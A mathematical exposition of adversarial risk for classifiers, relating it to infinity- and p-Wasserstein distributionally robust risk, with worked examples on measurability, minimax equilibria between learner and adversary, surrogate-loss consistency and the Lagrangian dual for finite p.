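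Adversarial risk is then well defined if the nominal distribution $P$ has a density, since $P$ gives probability zero to every set of zero volume. They state this result for every nominal distribution, but it can fail without a further condition on $P$. Suppose that $P$ is uniform on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in the plane. Let $N$ be a subset of $[0,1]$ that has no well-defined length, and let the classifier err exactly at the points $(s,\varepsilon)$ with $s\in N$. The error region lies on a line, so it has zero area and is Lebesgue measurable. In the Euclidean norm, the adversary can reach it from $(t,0)$ only if $t\in N$, so the adversarial risk would have to be the length of $N$, which is undefined.

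### Losses without a worst point

Suppose inputs are non-negative numbers, and the loss is $x$ for $x<1$ and 0 for $x \ge 1$. Suppose also that the nominal distribution has all its mass at 0, and that ε = 1. The adversary can then reach every point from 0 to 1. The loss approaches 1 as $x$ rises towards 1 but is 0 at $x=1$, so its supremum over these points is 1 and no point attains it.

Every distribution in the Wasserstein ball puts all its mass between 0 and 1, where the loss is below 1, so its expected loss is also below 1. Moving all the mass to $1-\delta$ gives an expected loss of $1-\delta$, which is as close to 1 as we like. Both risks therefore equal 1, but no distribution in the ball attains this value. Changing the loss at the point 1 from 0 to 1 would make it upper semicontinuous, and the adversary could then attain the worst case by moving all the mass there.

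The same idea works in general. For each $\delta>0$, let $T_\delta(x,y)$ be a point in the ε-ball around $x$ where the loss is at least $S_\varepsilon\ell(x,y)-\delta$. The distribution $Q_\delta$ of $(T_\delta(x,y),y)$ lies in the Wasserstein ball, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_\delta}[\ell]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_P[S_\varepsilon\ell]-\delta = R_\varepsilon-\delta.$$

Letting δ go to 0 shows that the robust risk is at least $R_\varepsilon$. If the worst-case loss is infinite at some inputs, $T_\delta$ can send those inputs to points where the loss is at least $1/\delta$.

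The map $T_\delta$ has to be measurable, since otherwise $Q_\delta$ is not a distribution. For a continuous loss on a box such as $[0,1]^m$, one can construct the map by listing the points of the box with rational coordinates and sending $x$ to the first point on the list that is within ε of $x$ and has a loss above $S_\varepsilon\ell(x,y)-\delta$. This map takes only countably many values, and the inputs sent to each value form a Borel set, so it is measurable. For upper semi-analytic losses, Pydi and Jog use a selection theorem from Bertsekas and Shreve's book on stochastic control.

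Their theorem assumes that the loss is upper semicontinuous to show that an adversary restricted to maps does as well as one that chooses whole distributions. However, the near-maximisers in their proof are themselves maps, so the argument gives the same equality for all upper semi-analytic losses. Upper semicontinuity is needed only to ensure that a worst-case distribution exists. The zero-one loss does not need it even for this, because a loss with two values always attains its supremum, and any point whose loss is within 1/2 of the supremum is therefore a worst point.

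In spaces other than $\mathbb{R}^m$, even a continuous loss may have no worst point in a closed ball. Let the inputs be the positive integers, with distance 1 between any two distinct inputs, and let the loss at $n$ be $1-1/n$. Every closed ball of radius 1 contains all the inputs, so the supremum of the loss over the ball is 1, but no input has a loss of 1. Pydi and Jog treat closed balls as compact when they prove that a worst-case distribution exists, so that part of their result can fail in such spaces, although the two risks are still equal.

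### Inputs exactly ε from an error

Suppose half of the examples are at −1 with label −1 and half are at 1 with label 1. The classifier predicts 1 for $x>0$ and −1 for $x\le0$, and ε is 1. Every example is at distance exactly 1 from the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong for its label, so the adversarial risk depends on how one treats this boundary case.

| The adversary succeeds if | At −1 | At 1 | Risk |
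|---|---|---|---|
| an error lies closer than ε (open ball) | No | No | 0 |
| an error lies at distance ε or less (closed ball) | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| errors come arbitrarily close to distance ε, or closer (closed expansion) | Yes | Yes | 1 |

The adversary can move 1 to 0, which the classifier labels −1. The adversary can also move −1 to 0, but the label −1 is then correct, and every positive number is more than 1 away from −1.

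The second row is the definition of adversarial risk in the theorem. The open-ball version avoids the measurability problem because a union of open balls is open and therefore Borel. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) uses open balls, so it does not need universal measurability. The closed expansion is also always Borel, but it counts some errors that the adversary can't cause with a budget of ε.

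Each version's probability lies between $P(D<\varepsilon)$ and $P(D\le\varepsilon)$, where $D$ is the distance from a random example's input to the error region for its label. The versions can differ only if $P(D=\varepsilon)>0$, which happens for at most countably many ε. If the inputs of each class have a density, the versions agree for every ε > 0, by the zero-volume result above. For a continuous loss on $\mathbb{R}^m$ or a box, open and closed balls give the same supremum, since each boundary point has nearby points inside the ball with almost the same loss.

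The choice between a closed and an open ball matters for digital images, where the distance between two of them often equals ε exactly. If pixel values are multiples of 1/255 and ε is 8/255 in the maximum norm, each pixel can change by up to eight steps in a closed ball and up to seven in an open ball.

The distinction between open and closed balls also applies to Wasserstein balls. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) show in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the condition $W_\infty<\varepsilon$ corresponds to open balls around the inputs. They also note that for finite $p$ and positive $\varepsilon$, replacing $W_p\le\varepsilon$ with $W_p<\varepsilon$ never changes the robust risk, because the risk varies continuously with the radius.

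### Couplings that attain the distance

The proof of the upper bound uses a coupling that moves no mass farther than ε. If the loss is discontinuous, couplings that only come close to meeting this limit may not be enough, as the last section showed.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a suitable coupling exists if the space is complete and separable and the transport cost is continuous. (A space is separable if some countable set comes arbitrarily close to every point.) For any distribution on such a space, some compact set contains all but an arbitrarily small share of the mass, so the compactness argument from the last section still works. Because the cost is continuous, the limiting coupling moves no mass farther than ε.

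They also show that the equality can fail without continuity. Let $P$ be uniform on the left edge of the unit square, and let the loss be 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere. Let the transport cost be 0 from a point to itself, 100 plus the horizontal and vertical distances between points at different heights, and 101 plus the horizontal distance between distinct points at the same height. This cost satisfies the triangle inequality, so it is a metric.

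A point sent straight across to the right edge moves a distance of 102, and a point that also changes height by $h > 0$ moves $101+h$. Every point sent to the right edge therefore moves more than 101. But the adversary can divide the left edge into intervals of length $h$ and swap neighbouring intervals while moving them across. The result is uniform on the right edge, every point moves $101+h$, and $h$ can be as small as we like. The $W_\infty$ distance between the two edges is therefore 101, although no coupling attains it. At radius 101, the robust risk is 1 and the adversarial risk is 0.

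### The interchangeability principle

Zhang and colleagues derive the equality from a general condition on when one may swap a supremum and an expectation. Let $\phi(\hat x,x)$ be the adversary's gain from moving mass from $\hat x$ to $x$. The interchangeability principle holds for φ if the supremum on the left below is measurable under $P$ and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat X\sim P}\Big[\sup_x \phi(\hat X,x)\Big] = \sup_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\hat X,X)\sim\gamma}\big[\phi(\hat X,X)\big],$$

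where γ ranges over all joint distributions whose first marginal is $P$. On the left, the adversary chooses the best destination separately for each point. On the right, it chooses one transport plan for the whole distribution.

For the infinity-Wasserstein problem, let $\phi(\hat x,x)$ be the loss at $x$ if $x$ is within ε of $\hat x$, and −∞ otherwise. The left-hand side is then the adversarial risk, and the right-hand side is the largest expected loss over all plans that move no mass farther than ε. The right-hand side equals the robust risk if each distribution in the ball has a coupling with the ball's center that attains the $W_\infty$ distance between them.

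The principle holds for all gains of the relevant kind exactly when the space and $P$ satisfy two conditions. First, projections of measurable sets of pairs must be measurable under $P$. Second, if every point has at least one permitted destination and the permitted pairs form a measurable set, some transport plan must use only permitted pairs. The second condition is weaker than requiring a measurable map, because the plan may choose destinations at random. Both conditions concern only pairs for which staying at the destination is also permitted.

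To see why these conditions suffice, we divide the starting points into groups by the value of the supremum, with one group for values between 0 and δ, another for values between δ and 2δ, and so on in both directions. In each group, we permit only destinations whose gain exceeds the group's lower limit. The second condition provides a plan for each group, and together these plans come within δ of the left-hand side. Points with an infinite supremum form a separate group, whose permitted destinations have gains above some large number.

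Both conditions hold for every nominal distribution on a complete separable metric space. They also hold if the nominal distribution is supported on finitely many points, because every function is then measurable under it. Zhang and colleagues combine the principle with the existence of a suitable coupling to prove the equality for any measurable loss with a nominal mean above −∞, provided that the space is complete and separable and the cost is continuous and finite.

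The label-preserving cost is not finite, but adding a finite relabelling cost above ε has the same effect. The resulting cost is continuous because the label set is finite, so the theorem covers classification.

| Result | Loss | Space of inputs | Nominal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Measurable, nominal mean above −∞ | Complete and separable, with a continuous finite cost | Any |
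| Frank and Niles-Weed, Lemma 3 | Borel, may be +∞ | $\mathbb{R}^d$ with any norm | Any finite measure |
| Pydi and Jog, Theorem 4 | Upper semi-analytic, non-negative | Complete and separable | Any |
| Pydi and Jog, Theorem 5 | Zero-one, Lebesgue-measurable error region | $\mathbb{R}^d$ with any norm | Stated for any, but needs a density |

Frank and Niles-Weed also prove a converse. They show that $W_\infty(P,Q)$ is the smallest ε for which

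$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h]\le\mathbb{E}_P[S_\varepsilon h]\quad\text{for every bounded continuous function } h.$$

If $Q$ lies outside the infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius ε, the mean of some bounded continuous loss under $Q$ exceeds that loss's adversarial risk. The ball is therefore the largest set of distributions over which the worst-case risk equals the adversarial risk for every such loss.

### Neural networks on images

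An ordinary image classifier trained with cross-entropy meets all of these conditions. Its linear maps, convolutions, ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero) and final softmax are all continuous. The softmax turns scores into positive probabilities, so the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, is continuous and finite. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the set of possible inputs is compact and the loss is bounded. The loss then has a maximum on every closed ε-ball, open balls give the same risk as closed ones, and a worst-case distribution exists for every nominal distribution.

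The zero-one loss of the same network is discontinuous, but its worst case is still Borel. Finitely many strict and non-strict inequalities between continuous scores define the error region, which is therefore a countable union of compact sets. The closed-ball expansion of a compact set is compact, so the expansion of the error region is also a countable union of compact sets. How the classifier breaks ties can still affect the risk when an example lies exactly ε from the decision boundary.

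Preprocessing that rounds pixel values makes the network discontinuous, so the cross-entropy may have no maximum on some ε-balls. The two risks are still equal because the loss is Borel. If the adversary can only use images with 256 possible values per pixel, there are finitely many inputs, so every loss is measurable and attains its maximum.

The theorem also requires the loss on each example to depend on that example alone. Batch normalization violates this during training because it rescales its inputs using their mean and variance over the batch. Changing one example can then change the loss on the others, so the adversary's problem no longer splits into a separate problem for each example. At test time, batch normalization normally uses a fixed mean and variance, so the theorem applies.

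## When the adversary must choose before seeing the classifier

The worst distribution in the ball generally depends on the classifier, so an attacker who must alter the data before the defender chooses a model can't tailor the distribution to that model. In binary classification, however, the attacker loses nothing by going first, as long as the defender can choose any measurable classifier.

### The game and its two values

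Let the labels be 0 and 1, with class proportions $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, and let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of inputs in the two classes. A classifier is a set $A$ of inputs that it labels 1; it labels the rest, $A^c$, 0. The adversary replaces $P_0$ and $P_1$ by distributions $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ within $W_\infty$ distance ε of them. The classifier's error is then

$$r(A,Q_0,Q_1)=\pi_0\,Q_0(A)+\pi_1\,Q_1(A^c).$$

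The learner wants this number to be small and the adversary wants it to be large, so they are playing a zero-sum game. Its value depends on who moves first:

$$\text{minimax}=\inf_A\ \sup_{Q_0,Q_1} r(A,Q_0,Q_1),\qquad \text{maximin}=\sup_{Q_0,Q_1}\ \inf_A r(A,Q_0,Q_1).$$

In the minimax value, the learner moves first and the adversary responds. This value is the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can achieve, by the equality for fixed classifiers. In the maximin value, the adversary commits first and the learner responds with the best classifier for $Q_0$ and $Q_1$, whose error is the Bayes error of the pair. This classifier predicts the class with more mass at each input, so its error there is the smaller mass.

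The maximin value is never above the minimax value, because a player who sees the opponent's choice can do at least as well as one who doesn't. A Nash equilibrium is a classifier $A^*$ and a pair $(Q_0^*,Q_1^*)$ such that neither player gains by changing their own choice alone:

$$r(A^*,Q_0,Q_1)\le r(A^*,Q_0^*,Q_1^*)\le r(A,Q_0^*,Q_1^*)\quad\text{for all permitted } A, Q_0, Q_1.$$

If an equilibrium exists, both values equal $r(A^*,Q_0^*,Q_1^*)$, and the order of play does not matter.

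### An example with four points

Suppose class 0 has points at −3 and −1, class 1 has points at 1 and 3, each point carries a quarter of the total mass, and ε = 1. The adversary can move both inner points to 0 and leave the outer points alone. Each class then has a quarter of the total mass at 0, so every classifier errs on at least a quarter of the mass, whichever label it gives to 0. The maximin value is therefore at least 1/4.

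The classifier that predicts 1 for $x>0$ and 0 otherwise fails on the point at 1 if the adversary moves that point to 0. The point at −1 can also reach 0, but the prediction there is correct for class 0, and the outer points stay at least 2 away from 0. This classifier has an adversarial risk of 1/4, so the minimax value is at most 1/4. Both values are therefore 1/4, and the threshold at 0 and the pair with both inner points at 0 form an equilibrium.

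A distribution that is worst for the equilibrium classifier can still be a poor choice when the adversary must choose first. The adversary also gets 1/4 against the threshold at 0 by moving the point at 1 to 0 and leaving −1 where it is. But if the adversary commits to this distribution, the learner can put the threshold at −0.5 and make no errors. The adversary can respond by moving −1 to 0 and leaving 1 where it is, the learner can then avoid all errors with a threshold at 0.5, and the two can keep alternating forever. Each of these thresholds still has an adversarial risk of 1/4. Only moving both inner points to 0 guarantees the adversary 1/4 against every classifier.

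### The minimax theorem for binary classification

Pydi and Jog prove that the two values are equal for the zero-one loss under general conditions. The lowest achievable adversarial risk is therefore the Bayes error of the hardest pair of class distributions in the two balls:

$$\inf_A R_\varepsilon(A)=\sup_{\substack{W_\infty(P_0,Q_0)\le\varepsilon\\ W_\infty(P_1,Q_1)\le\varepsilon}}\ \inf_A r(A,Q_0,Q_1).$$

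When the classes are equally common, the equality reduces to a matching problem. Let $D_\varepsilon$ be the smallest share of mass that a coupling of $P_0$ and $P_1$ can leave in pairs more than 2ε apart. If two points are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint, shifting each by at most ε, and no classifier can tell them apart there. Moving all such pairs to their midpoints forces a Bayes error of at least $\tfrac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$.

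The learner can bring the adversarial risk arbitrarily close to $\tfrac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$. By a theorem of Strassen, $D_\varepsilon$ is the supremum, over closed sets $B$, of the probability of $B$ under $P_1$ minus the probability under $P_0$ of the points within 2ε of $B$. Suppose the classifier predicts 1 at every point within ε of $B$. The adversary can't move a class 1 point in $B$ out of this region, and can move a class 0 point into it only if the point starts within 2ε of $B$. Choosing $B$ so that the difference in probabilities is close to $D_\varepsilon$ therefore brings the risk close to $\tfrac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$.

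In the four-point example, −1 and 1 are the only points from different classes within distance 2 of each other. Half of each class therefore cannot be matched to the other class within that distance, so $D_\varepsilon=1/2$ and the lowest adversarial risk is $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac12)=\tfrac14$. Taking $B=\{3\}$ gives a classifier that predicts 1 only between 2 and 4. It misclassifies the point at 1 even without an adversary, but its adversarial risk is also 1/4. Two classifiers can thus have the same adversarial risk but different accuracy on unaltered data.

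The adversary's half of the argument requires a midpoint between any two inputs, which every normed vector space has. In $\mathbb{R}^d$, Pydi and Jog instead build on Huber and Strassen's 1973 work on minimax hypothesis tests, which also gives them an optimal classifier. In 2022, Frank and Niles-Weed restated this result assuming that both classes have densities, an assumption that excludes the four-point example. Their 2023 paper, *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, removed the assumption and showed that some optimal classifier is a Borel set.

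| Result | Inputs and classes | Does a hardest pair exist? | Does a best classifier exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pydi and Jog, Theorem 8 | $\mathbb{R}^d$, classes with densities | Yes | Yes |
| Pydi and Jog, Theorem 10 | Complete separable space with midpoints, equally common classes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Pydi and Jog, Theorem 11 | Complete separable space with midpoints, any class proportions | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
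| Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), Theorem 1 | $\mathbb{R}^d$, any classes | Yes | Yes |

The two values are equal in every row. Where an optimum may not exist, each player can still get as close to the common value as they like. Pydi and Jog call this an approximate equilibrium.

### Splitting mass when the adversary moves first

Splitting the mass at a point doesn't help the adversary against a fixed classifier, but it can help when the adversary must commit first. Suppose class 0 has mass 1/2 at 0, class 1 has mass 1/4 at each of −2 and 2, and ε = 1. The adversary can send half of class 0 to −1 and half to 1, and move the class 1 points to the same two places. Both classes then have equal mass at each place, so the Bayes error is 1/2. An adversary who must keep the mass at 0 together can move it to meet only one of the class 1 points, which gives a Bayes error of 1/4.

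The minimax value is 1/2 in both versions of this game, because in the minimax problem the adversary responds to a fixed classifier. When the adversary can only use maps, the maximin value is 1/4, which is below the minimax value, so the game has no equilibrium.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues also found, in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), that no equilibrium exists when both players are deterministic. Pydi and Jog attribute the conflict with their own theorem to a difference in the rules, because Pinot and colleagues penalize the adversary instead of limiting each move to ε. The example shows that an equilibrium can fail to exist even with the usual limit if the adversary can't split mass.

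Splitting matters less for continuous data. For the surrogate losses discussed next, Frank and Niles-Weed note that maps produce the hardest pair if both classes have densities and the norm is strictly convex, like the Euclidean norm. They leave open whether maps can also produce a hardest pair under the maximum norm.

### Surrogate losses

A network usually produces a score $f(x)$ and predicts class 1 if the score is positive. Training minimises a surrogate for the zero-one loss, usually $\varphi(f(x))$ on class 1 and $\varphi(-f(x))$ on class 0. With $\varphi(s)=\log(1+e^{-s})$, this is cross-entropy for two classes. In 2022, Frank and Niles-Weed extended the minimax theorem to every $\varphi$ that is non-negative, non-increasing and lower semicontinuous (at a jump it takes the lower value) and tends to 0 as its argument grows. Their result holds for any class distributions in $\mathbb{R}^d$.

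Suppose that after the adversary's move a share η of the mass at some input belongs to class 1. The lowest expected loss there is

$$C_\varphi(\eta)=\inf_{s}\ \big[\eta\,\varphi(s)+(1-\eta)\,\varphi(-s)\big].$$

For the zero-one loss this quantity is $\min(\eta,1-\eta)$, and for cross-entropy it is the entropy of the label. By the theorem, the lowest adversarial surrogate risk equals the largest average of $C_\varphi(\eta)$ that the adversary can produce within the two balls. In the four-point example, half of the mass ends up at 0 with $\eta = 1/2$, and the outer points contribute nothing, so the value for cross-entropy is $\tfrac12\log 2\approx0.35$. The learner attains this value with a score that is 0 between −2 and 2, $+\infty$ at 2 and above, and $-\infty$ at −2 and below, but can only approach it with finite scores.

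Frank and Niles-Weed also show that a score function and a pair of distributions are both optimal exactly when the pair is a worst-case attack on the function and the function has the lowest possible loss at almost every input under the pair. So every optimal pair is a worst-case attack on every optimal score function.

They suggest that this may explain transfer attacks, in which adversarial examples made for one network also fool another. On their account, the strongest attack depends on the data distribution rather than on the particular model. The theorem covers only exact minimisers of the adversarial surrogate risk over all measurable functions. They expect the attack to also work on a network whose risk is close to the minimum, but they do not prove this and have no method for computing the attack.

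Even when a minimax theorem holds for each loss, driving the adversarial risk to its minimum for one loss may not do so for another. In the four-point example, suppose the score is instead $1/n$ from just above −2 up to 0 and $-1/n$ from just above 0 to just below 2, and the outer scores grow with $n$. The adversarial cross-entropy tends to its minimum, but the adversary can make the classifier fail on both inner points, so the adversarial error stays at 1/2 instead of 1/4. A surrogate loss is adversarially consistent if driving its adversarial risk to the minimum always drives the adversarial error to its minimum too. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) use a similar construction, with two identical classes spread over a ball, to show that no convex surrogate is adversarially consistent.

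A continuous surrogate is consistent exactly when $C_\varphi(1/2)<\varphi(0)$, which means that a score of 0 is never the best choice for an input equally likely to belong to either class. The ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 at score 0 to 0 at some positive score and is constant elsewhere, meets this condition, but cross-entropy does not. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) describes a finer result that relates consistency for losses like cross-entropy to whether the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk is essentially unique.

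### Restricted classes of classifiers

In the minimax theorem, the learner can choose any measurable set $A$. To see why this matters, suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, as with digital images, and let the learner randomise, predicting class 1 at $x$ with probability $g(x)$. The adversary knows $g$ but not the outcome of the draw. The error is linear in $g$ for a fixed pair $(Q_0,Q_1)$ and linear in the pair for a fixed $g$, and each player chooses from a compact convex set. The two values are therefore equal by von Neumann's minimax theorem.

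The learner can now remove the randomness. Draw a threshold $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and let $A_t$ be the set of inputs where $g(x)>t$. The probability that $A_t$ contains a point of the ε-ball around $x$ is the largest value of $g$ on the ball. The probability that some point of the ball lies outside $A_t$ is the largest value of $1-g$. Averaging over examples gives

$$R_\varepsilon(g)=\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon(A_t)\,dt,$$

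so at least one of the classifiers $A_t$ has an adversarial risk no higher than that of $g$. This step works only if the learner is allowed to use $A_t$. Networks of a fixed size may include two classifiers but not the one obtained by thresholding their average.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two classifiers. Class 0 has half of the mass, all at 0, class 1 has a quarter at −1 and a quarter at 1, and ε is 1. One classifier predicts class 1 only below −1/2 and the other only above 1/2. Each has an adversarial risk of 1, because the adversary can move the class 1 points to 0 and the class 0 point to the side where the classifier predicts 1. If the learner picks between them by a coin toss, the adversary has to guess the side, and the risk falls to 3/4. An adversary who moves first can also guarantee a risk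 of 3/4, by moving class 1 to 0 and sending half of class 0 to each side. With these two classifiers, the minimax value is therefore 1 and the maximin value is 3/4.

The gap disappears if the learner can use every classifier. Always predicting class 0 has a risk of 1/2, and the adversary can force a risk of 1/2 by moving everything to 0. Thresholding the coin toss at any $t \ge 1/2$ gives this constant classifier, which is not one of the original two.

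Meunier and colleagues prove that randomising over a model's parameters closes the gap for any bounded loss that is upper semicontinuous in the input. Their result covers networks of fixed size, although the learner may only be able to approach the optimal mixture. They also show that randomising does not help a learner who moves second, so the gap for single networks equals the amount by which a mixture could lower the best adversarial risk. Adversarial training normally produces one network, so it may not reach an equilibrium even with perfect optimisation.

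The size of the gap is hard to measure for practical networks. Pinot and colleagues report that a randomised defence correctly classified 55% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, under an adaptive attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. But an attack may miss the worst perturbation, so these figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the difference between them does not measure the gap.

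## Finite p: one budget shared across all inputs

A p-Wasserstein ball with finite p limits an average of the distances moved, not the largest one. The adversary can therefore move some inputs farther than ε if it moves others less. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) contrasts the "average-budget geometry" of finite p with the "worst-displacement geometry" of $W_\infty$.

### The larger ball

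The p-th-power mean of the distances moved never exceeds the largest distance, so the p-Wasserstein ball contains the infinity-Wasserstein ball of the same radius. Its robust risk is therefore at least the adversarial risk:

$$R_\varepsilon=\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=:R_{p,\varepsilon}.$$

An upper bound on the Wasserstein robust risk $R_{p,\varepsilon}$ is therefore also an upper bound on adversarial risk, but an upper bound on adversarial risk need not bound $R_{p,\varepsilon}$. Power means increase with their order, so $R_{p,\varepsilon}$ never increases as $p$ rises.

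The difference between the balls can be large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, any two images are at most 1 apart in the maximum norm. With ε = 0.1 and $p=2$, the mean squared distance can be at most 0.01, so the adversary can replace 1% of the images with any other images, as long as it keeps their labels. With $p=1$ it can replace 10%, and with $p=4$ only 0.01%. With $p=\infty$ it can't change any pixel of any image by more than 0.1.

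### The adversary's problem on a sample

For a sample $\hat z^1,\dots,\hat z^n$, let $Q_i$ describe where the adversary sends the mass that starts at $\hat z^i$, and let $d$ be the label-preserving distance. The adversary's problem is to maximise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_i}[\ell(z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_i}\big[d(z,\hat z^i)^p\big]\le\varepsilon^p.$$

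If the adversary keeps each point's mass together, this becomes a search for $n$ moved points:

$$\max_{z^1,\dots,z^n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z^i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d(z^i,\hat z^i)^p\le\varepsilon^p.$$

As at $p=\infty$, the objective has a separate term for each point, but one constraint now links all the points. We call $\varepsilon^p$ the budget and the mean of $d^p$ the cost of a plan.

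The earlier example puts probability 1/3 on each of 0, 1 and 3, with loss $x^2$ and ε = 0.5. At $p=\infty$ the adversary moves every point by 0.5, and the expected loss is 4.92. At $p=2$ the three squared distances may sum to at most $3\times0.25=0.75$, and these same moves reach that limit. But moving the first point raises its loss by only 0.25. If the adversary leaves that point at 0 and still moves the second by 0.5, it can move the third by $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$. The third point's loss then rises from 12.25 to 13.74, and the expected loss rises to 5.33.

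The adversary can do better still by moving the middle point less. The loss after moves $\delta_i$ is the squared length of the vector $(0,1,3)+(\delta_1,\delta_2,\delta_3)$, and the budget limits the length of $\delta$ to $\sqrt{0.75}$. The best $\delta$ points in the same direction as $(0,1,3)$, which gives moves of 0, 0.27 and 0.82 and an expected loss of

$$\frac{0^2+1.27^2+3.82^2}{3}\approx5.41.$$

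Splitting mass does not raise this value, as the dual formula below confirms. The last point moves well beyond 0.5, so ε no longer bounds the distance any single input can move. In a sample of $n$ points, the adversary can use the whole budget on one of them and move it by $\varepsilon n^{1/p}$.

### A price for moving mass

One can separate the points again by charging for movement instead of limiting it. Let the adversary pay $\lambda d^p$ per unit of mass for a move of length $d$, where $\lambda\ge0$ is the same for all points. For any plan within the budget, with $Z$ the original example and $Z'$ the moved one,

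$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z')]\ \le\ \lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Z')-\lambda d(Z,Z')^p\big]\ \le\ \lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_z\big\{\ell(z)-\lambda d(Z,z)^p\big\}\Big].$$

The first inequality adds $\lambda$ times the unused budget, which is nonnegative. The second replaces each destination with the best one for that $\lambda$. Every $\lambda \ge 0$ therefore gives an upper bound on the robust risk.

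To see that some price gives the exact value, let $V(\rho)$ be the largest expected loss with budget ρ. Suppose one plan costs $\rho_1$ and another costs $\rho_2$. Sending half of every point's mass according to each plan costs $(\rho_1+\rho_2)/2$ and gives the average of the two expected losses. $V$ is therefore concave, and if it is finite, its graph at $\rho=\varepsilon^p>0$ lies below a tangent line with some slope $\lambda^*\ge0$. Every plan, whatever its cost, then satisfies

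$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z')]\ \le\ V(\varepsilon^p)+\lambda^*\big(\mathbb{E}[d(Z,Z')^p]-\varepsilon^p\big).$$

Apply this to a plan that sends each point to its best destination at the price $\lambda^*$, or arbitrarily close to the best if no destination is best. Rearranging shows that the upper bound at $\lambda^*$ is at most $V(\varepsilon^p)$. Together, the two inequalities give the dual formula:

$$R_{p,\varepsilon}=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_z\big\{\ell(z)-\lambda d(Z,z)^p\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

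If $V$ is infinite, so is the right-hand side for every λ. Zhang and colleagues prove the formula in much the same way, using the Legendre transform, which describes a concave function by its tangents. The formula holds for every $\varepsilon>0$ whenever their interchangeability principle does, but it can fail at $\varepsilon=0$. If the distribution puts all its mass at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else, the risk is 1 for any positive budget and 0 for a budget of zero, but the right-hand side is 1 in both cases.

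Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, derive the formula by constructing nearly optimal transport plans. They take one multiplier slightly below $\lambda^*$, at which the adversary's plan uses at least the budget, and one slightly above, at which it uses at most the budget. A mixture of the two plans then meets the budget.

### Who moves, and how far

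Once λ is fixed, the adversary can treat each point separately. It moves a point only if the gain in loss exceeds the penalty for moving it, and stops where moving farther would add more penalty than loss. Raising λ never increases the total budget used, so the adversary can search for the λ that uses exactly the whole budget. If the adversary would use less than the budget even with no penalty, λ is zero. This happens, for example, when every nominal point is already where the loss is largest.

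In the three-point example with $p=2$, the adversary chooses $x$ to maximise $x^2-\lambda(x-\hat x)^2$ for each nominal point $\hat x$. For $\lambda>1$, setting the derivative to zero gives a move of

$$x-\hat x=\frac{\hat x}{\lambda-1}.$$

The point at 0 stays there, because moving it by δ would raise the loss by $\delta^2$ but add a larger penalty, $\lambda\delta^2$. The point at 3 moves three times as far as the point at 1.

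| Price λ | Moves from 0, 1 and 3 | Mean squared distance | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.83 | 5.75 |
| 4.65 | 0, 0.27, 0.82 | 0.25 | 5.41 |
| 6 | 0, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.13 | 5.50 |

With a multiplier of 3, the adversary would exceed the budget of 0.25, and with 6 it would leave almost half of it unused. With 4.65 it uses the whole budget, and the bound equals the expected loss of its plan, so no plan within the budget does better. The multiplier is also the rate at which the risk rises with the budget. Here $V(\rho)=(\sqrt{10/3}+\sqrt\rho)^2$, whose slope at $\rho=0.25$ is 4.65.

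For a differentiable loss, a point that moves a distance $D>0$ and isn't stopped by the edge of the input space ends where

$$\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*=\lambda p D^{\,p-1}.$$

The left-hand side is the dual norm of the gradient at the destination, which measures how fast the loss can rise there. For $p>1$, the distance a point moves is proportional to this slope raised to the power $1/(p-1)$. At $p=2$ the distance is proportional to the slope itself, and for large $p$ points with very different slopes move nearly equal distances. At $p=1$ the distance drops out of the condition, so the Lagrange multiplier on the budget does not by itself determine how far a point moves.

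*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* describes the result as an empirical risk in which each sample is replaced by its worst penalised perturbation. The correct penalty weight $\lambda^*$ depends on the model, since doubling the loss doubles $\lambda^*$. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi instead fix λ in advance and train against the resulting adversary, although Staib and Jegelka point out that no closed formula gives the λ for a chosen ε.

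### Why the infinity-Wasserstein ball needs no common price

At $p=\infty$ the adversary's problem already separates into one problem per point, so the formula for the robust risk has no multiplier. In the three-point example, the adversary stops at 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, where the loss is rising at rates of 1, 3 and 7 per unit of distance. An adversary with a shared budget would move the first point less and the last point more, but the pointwise adversary can't make this exchange, so the rates stay unequal.

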